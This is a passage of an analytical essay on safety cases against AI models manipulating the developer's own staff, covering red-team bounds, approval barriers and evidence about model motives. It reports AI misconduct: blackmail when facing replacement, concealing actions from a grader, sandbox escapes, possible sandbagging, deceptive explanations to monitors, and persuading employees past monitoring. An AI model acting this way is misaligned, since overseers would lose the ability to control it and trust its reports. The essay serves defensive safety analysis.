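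The same scale shows why it matters if an AI attacker's success rate rises with practice. If doubling its practice raises its success rate on the harmless request from 15% to 20%, that is a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations. The same gain would nearly double a success rate of 0.1% on the harmful request, and doubling practice again might nearly double it once more.

Reviewers should also look for methods the developer never tried. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes tests of whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out hidden side tasks. Anthropic optimised the prompts and tried a version of the model that refused less, but did not train the model on those tasks. It said that it therefore couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. A persuasion test that also left out such training would leave the same doubt.

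To find out whether a bound depends on overseers resisting persuasion, a reviewer can assume that one overseer approves everything and repeat the calculation. For the invented company with 20 requests a year, the risk would rise from 1% to about 9%, because everything would then depend on the second approver. More trials could show how reliable she is, but the company would still depend on her, so it should change what the two approvals can release.

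A growing role is easier to deal with because the company can count serious requests, list the model's permissions and check what it stores about each person. Going from 20 serious requests a year to 40 would double the risk to about 2%. Testing another half-year of shared work takes half a year, but the company can cancel a permission or delete stored notes in an afternoon, so it makes sense to restrict first and retest later.

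### When a new model arrives

Anthropic says in its April update that its assessment doesn't automatically extend to similar later models, because a model's alignment (how far it pursues the goals its developers intend) is very sensitive to the details of its later training. The company expects to redo the analysis for new training runs that could change the result.

A developer may also apply an earlier model's risk verdict to a new model by comparing the two. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it showed no new concerning alignment properties. This approach saves a lot of work and may be sensible for many risks, but it would be a weak argument about persuasion because overall capability is a poor guide to how persuasive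 a model is.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a trend. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic presented the alignment risk of its November models as a list of changes from the previous case. He likes the format but fears that old arguments will stay in use for too long because each small change gets dismissed. Suppose five releases in a row each add 0.1 standard deviations to a model's persuasive lead. No single step looks important, but together they raise a success rate of 0.1% to nearly 0.5%. Evaluators therefore need to compare each new model with the one in the original trials as well as with its predecessor.

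The developer also has to test the version that staff will use. According to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version gives a cautious result, but only for the skill at which it is stronger.

### What parity with experts ends

Dassanayake and colleagues expect that once models match human experts, it will become hard to justify a red team's result as an upper bound. At parity, the red team has no shortfall and the bound still holds. After that, the shortfall can grow without anyone being able to measure it, because only the model itself is a strong enough attacker to reveal it. It may also grow quickly. Dassanayake and colleagues note that abilities often emerge suddenly as models get larger, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among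 the limitations of its August assessment.

On this view, a bound from human red teamers is already doubtful unless a direct comparison on the overseer's own task shows that the red team still persuades better than the model.

Others would answer that parity matters only if the bound relies on people resisting persuasion. If no one person can release the model's weights, a model that becomes twice as persuasive still can't get them by persuading one person. Such a barrier seems the most dependable answer to parity when the developer can define and count the harmful act.

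The barriers are still vulnerable because people design them, maintain them and grant exceptions. Anthropic used Mythos Preview in research and in its work on security and deployment safeguards. An engineer who takes a persuasive model's advice on an approval system could leave a gap in it, even if no one asks for a harmful approval. Whoever tests the barrier should therefore not rely on the model's explanation of how the barrier works. Barriers also don't protect against gradual influence over research.

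### If persuasion has natural limits

Simon and other sceptics have a good argument for doubting that models' superiority in persuasion experiments matters as much as it seems. A better chess program can keep winning, but a persuader needs another person to give way, and that person has commitments and can end the conversation. Eight different strategies had fairly similar effects on whether people signed petitions, and AI's effect on political opinions had mostly faded ten months later. A model might therefore be far more skilled than a professional and still get few additional approvals.

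But a limit on persuasion helps a safety case only if it is low enough. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, about 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command even though no one argued for it. A limit on persuasion offers little protection to people who aren't paying attention. The evidence for such a limit also comes mostly from average effects in short conversations.

A developer could use the sceptics' argument if, as attackers grew stronger, their success on the approval task levelled off below the limit in the safety claim. The model's exact skill would then matter much less. Without such a result, the possibility of a ceiling is a reason to run the test.

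### Relying on the model's motives

If a developer can't bound how often manipulation would succeed, it can try to show that the model won't attempt it. This is the trustworthiness argument. With 200 requests a year and a shortfall of 0.5, the invented company's annual risk was 9.5%, assuming the system always tries. If there were only a 10% chance that the system would ever try, the risk would fall to just under 1% without any change to the approval process. But no trial supports that 10%, so the company would need good evidence from elsewhere.

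*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports some encouraging results from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This matters for manipulation because developers can't train a model on every situation in which it might mislead an overseer, so they need good conduct to carry over to situations the training left out.

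In the same experiments, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer could therefore train a model until it stopped manipulating simulated overseers, yet learn little about how it would treat real ones. A reviewer should ask what the training examples looked like and give more weight to a good score on a test that doesn't resemble them.

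Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over and others don't. But a safety case depends on whether one particular model's training has carried over to months of work with staff, and success on fictional dilemmas is weak evidence of that.

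Earlier failures fit Lindsey's description. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated cases in which it faced replacement, according to the system card that Dassanayake and colleagues cite. Anthropic believes that its models learned this behaviour from their initial training text and that later training didn't suppress it enough. More recently, Anthropic and outside researchers described other failures by frontier models in high-stakes simulations. In one, a model mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A model can behave well in most settings and still do such things in a few.

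Examining a model's internal activity may eventually give better evidence of its motives than watching its behaviour. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that when Mythos Preview broke rules, Anthropic's tools picked up internal patterns related to concealment and strategic manipulation. In one training episode, the model worked out how to hide its actions from a grader without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic calls the final model greatly improved. The tools can expose a bad motive that the written reasoning leaves out, but nobody has shown that they would find every such motive.

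### Why good behaviour in tests is not enough

The simplest reason is that a model has many more opportunities to manipulate people in deployment than in testing. If a thousand test conversations contain no manipulation attempts, the 95% upper limit on the rate of attempts is about 0.3%. In a company with 2.5 million exchanges a year, that rate would still allow about 7,500 attempts.

Tests may also leave out the people or circumstances that lead a model to manipulate. In work by Williams and others, cited by Dassanayake and colleagues, models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else. A test with few vulnerable users would have detected little of this manipulation.

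Models that recognise tests are another problem. Anthropic gave several models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and escaping was the only way to solve most of them. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of this improvement may be better behaviour under observation, since Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than earlier models did. The measured rate also changed this much between versions in under a year, which is another reason not to assume that a new model has the same propensity as an earlier one.

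Anthropic accepts in its April update that a model with harmful goals could decide that it can't risk discovery and do nothing noticeable for many months. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because they were too bad at hiding things to follow such a plan without giving some sign of it.

The case for trust therefore depends partly on another claim about inability. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's account of the August report, says the report's most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. In many of its other claims, Anthropic infers that a danger is unlikely because nobody has seen signs of it, which works only if the model couldn't have hidden the signs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in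 Mythos 5.2, which weakened some of its supporting claims, though Anthropic judged that the conclusions still held.

A persuasive model could undermine this argument too, by convincing the people who review its behaviour that a warning sign is harmless. Evidence about the model's motives may justify a lower estimate of risk, but it is a poor replacement for barriers if the people who assess it are the same people the model might manipulate.

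### How developers treat influence over their own staff

Anthropic's definition of the threat does include manipulation. Both its April update and its August report cover a model that could "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" an organisation's systems or decision-making. But none of the specific routes to harm that Anthropic lists is the persuasion of its own employees. The six in April were:

- widespread underperformance in safety research
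- targeted sabotage of that research
- hidden flaws in code
- corrupted training data for later models
- escape of the model's weights
- an unmonitored copy of the model running inside the company

In August, Anthropic added undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. The second could well involve persuasion, but the people being persuaded would be other organisations' staff.

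Anthropic argued in April that the six routes, together with others that have similar risk factors and safeguards, cover the vast majority of the risk, though it doesn't claim that its list is complete. Persuasion may not have similar safeguards. Anthropic expects that a model trying to copy out its own weights would have to take several highly suspicious actions, which Anthropic's monitoring would have a chance to catch. If the model persuaded an employee to take those actions with her own permissions, monitoring of the model might show only their conversation.

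The abilities Anthropic examined in April don't fill this gap. A model could be bad at reasoning without a readable trace, keeping secrets, and acting carefully at the right moment, and still be good at convincing an engineer. Anthropic also treats close human involvement as making harm less likely. That is reasonable for sabotage in code, but each additional person is also someone the model could influence.

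In one section of the August report, Claude reviews the risk assessment. This review may help find errors, but a model could also use it to influence the people who decide how far to trust Anthropic's models, so a claim about manipulation should cover it.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from its earlier rating of very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change doesn't reflect a new finding about persuasion.

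Outside reviewers have had limited means to fill the gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) puts "indirect undermining of human control" out of scope. That category could include influence over staff.

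OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses harmful manipulation but covers internal use more narrowly. OpenAI applies its risk process to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that come from circumventing oversight. Persuading an overseer to approve something would arguably count, but the wording lets OpenAI decide which cases to include. Its recent changes have mostly strengthened technical barriers. In August, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These barriers also protect against a persuasive model, provided that it can't get them lifted by persuading just one person.

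Google DeepMind's framework treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse. The company's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on an analogy with past employees. That analogy is weakest when an employee acts on a model's advice, because past employees had no such advice.

### Models held back from release

In November 2026, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want training to stop. One concern is that the most advanced internal models reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

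If that is accurate, models are already misleading overseers, which is a form of manipulation, but it doesn't show that they can talk someone into a harmful approval. In Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, an unnamed researcher expects worse from models that are smarter than people, saying "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". These anonymous accounts come from people with inside knowledge, so they are a good reason to test for manipulation, but they can't supply a number for a safety case.

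Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. It later told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This is especially true of models that can manipulate people. Holding such a model back protects the public, but the staff who keep using it include the people who can widen its access or release its weights.

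The published experiments may also understate what these employees face, because the researchers mostly tested models that the public could use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model more capable than Mythos 5. The outside account of the August report describes the model as only slightly more capable overall. Outsiders can't measure how persuasive such a model is without access, so the developer has to run the comparison with its red team or arrange for someone else to do it.

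A developer should decide whether the argument still holds before the model reaches most of its staff. Anthropic's August report covers a review before internal deployment, and OpenAI now requires one before a model moves from research to employee use. If the reviewers have no current manipulation bound for the new model, they can still restrict its permissions and keep it away from the people who control its weights. These restrictions will be much harder to impose once hundreds of employees depend on the model for their daily work.
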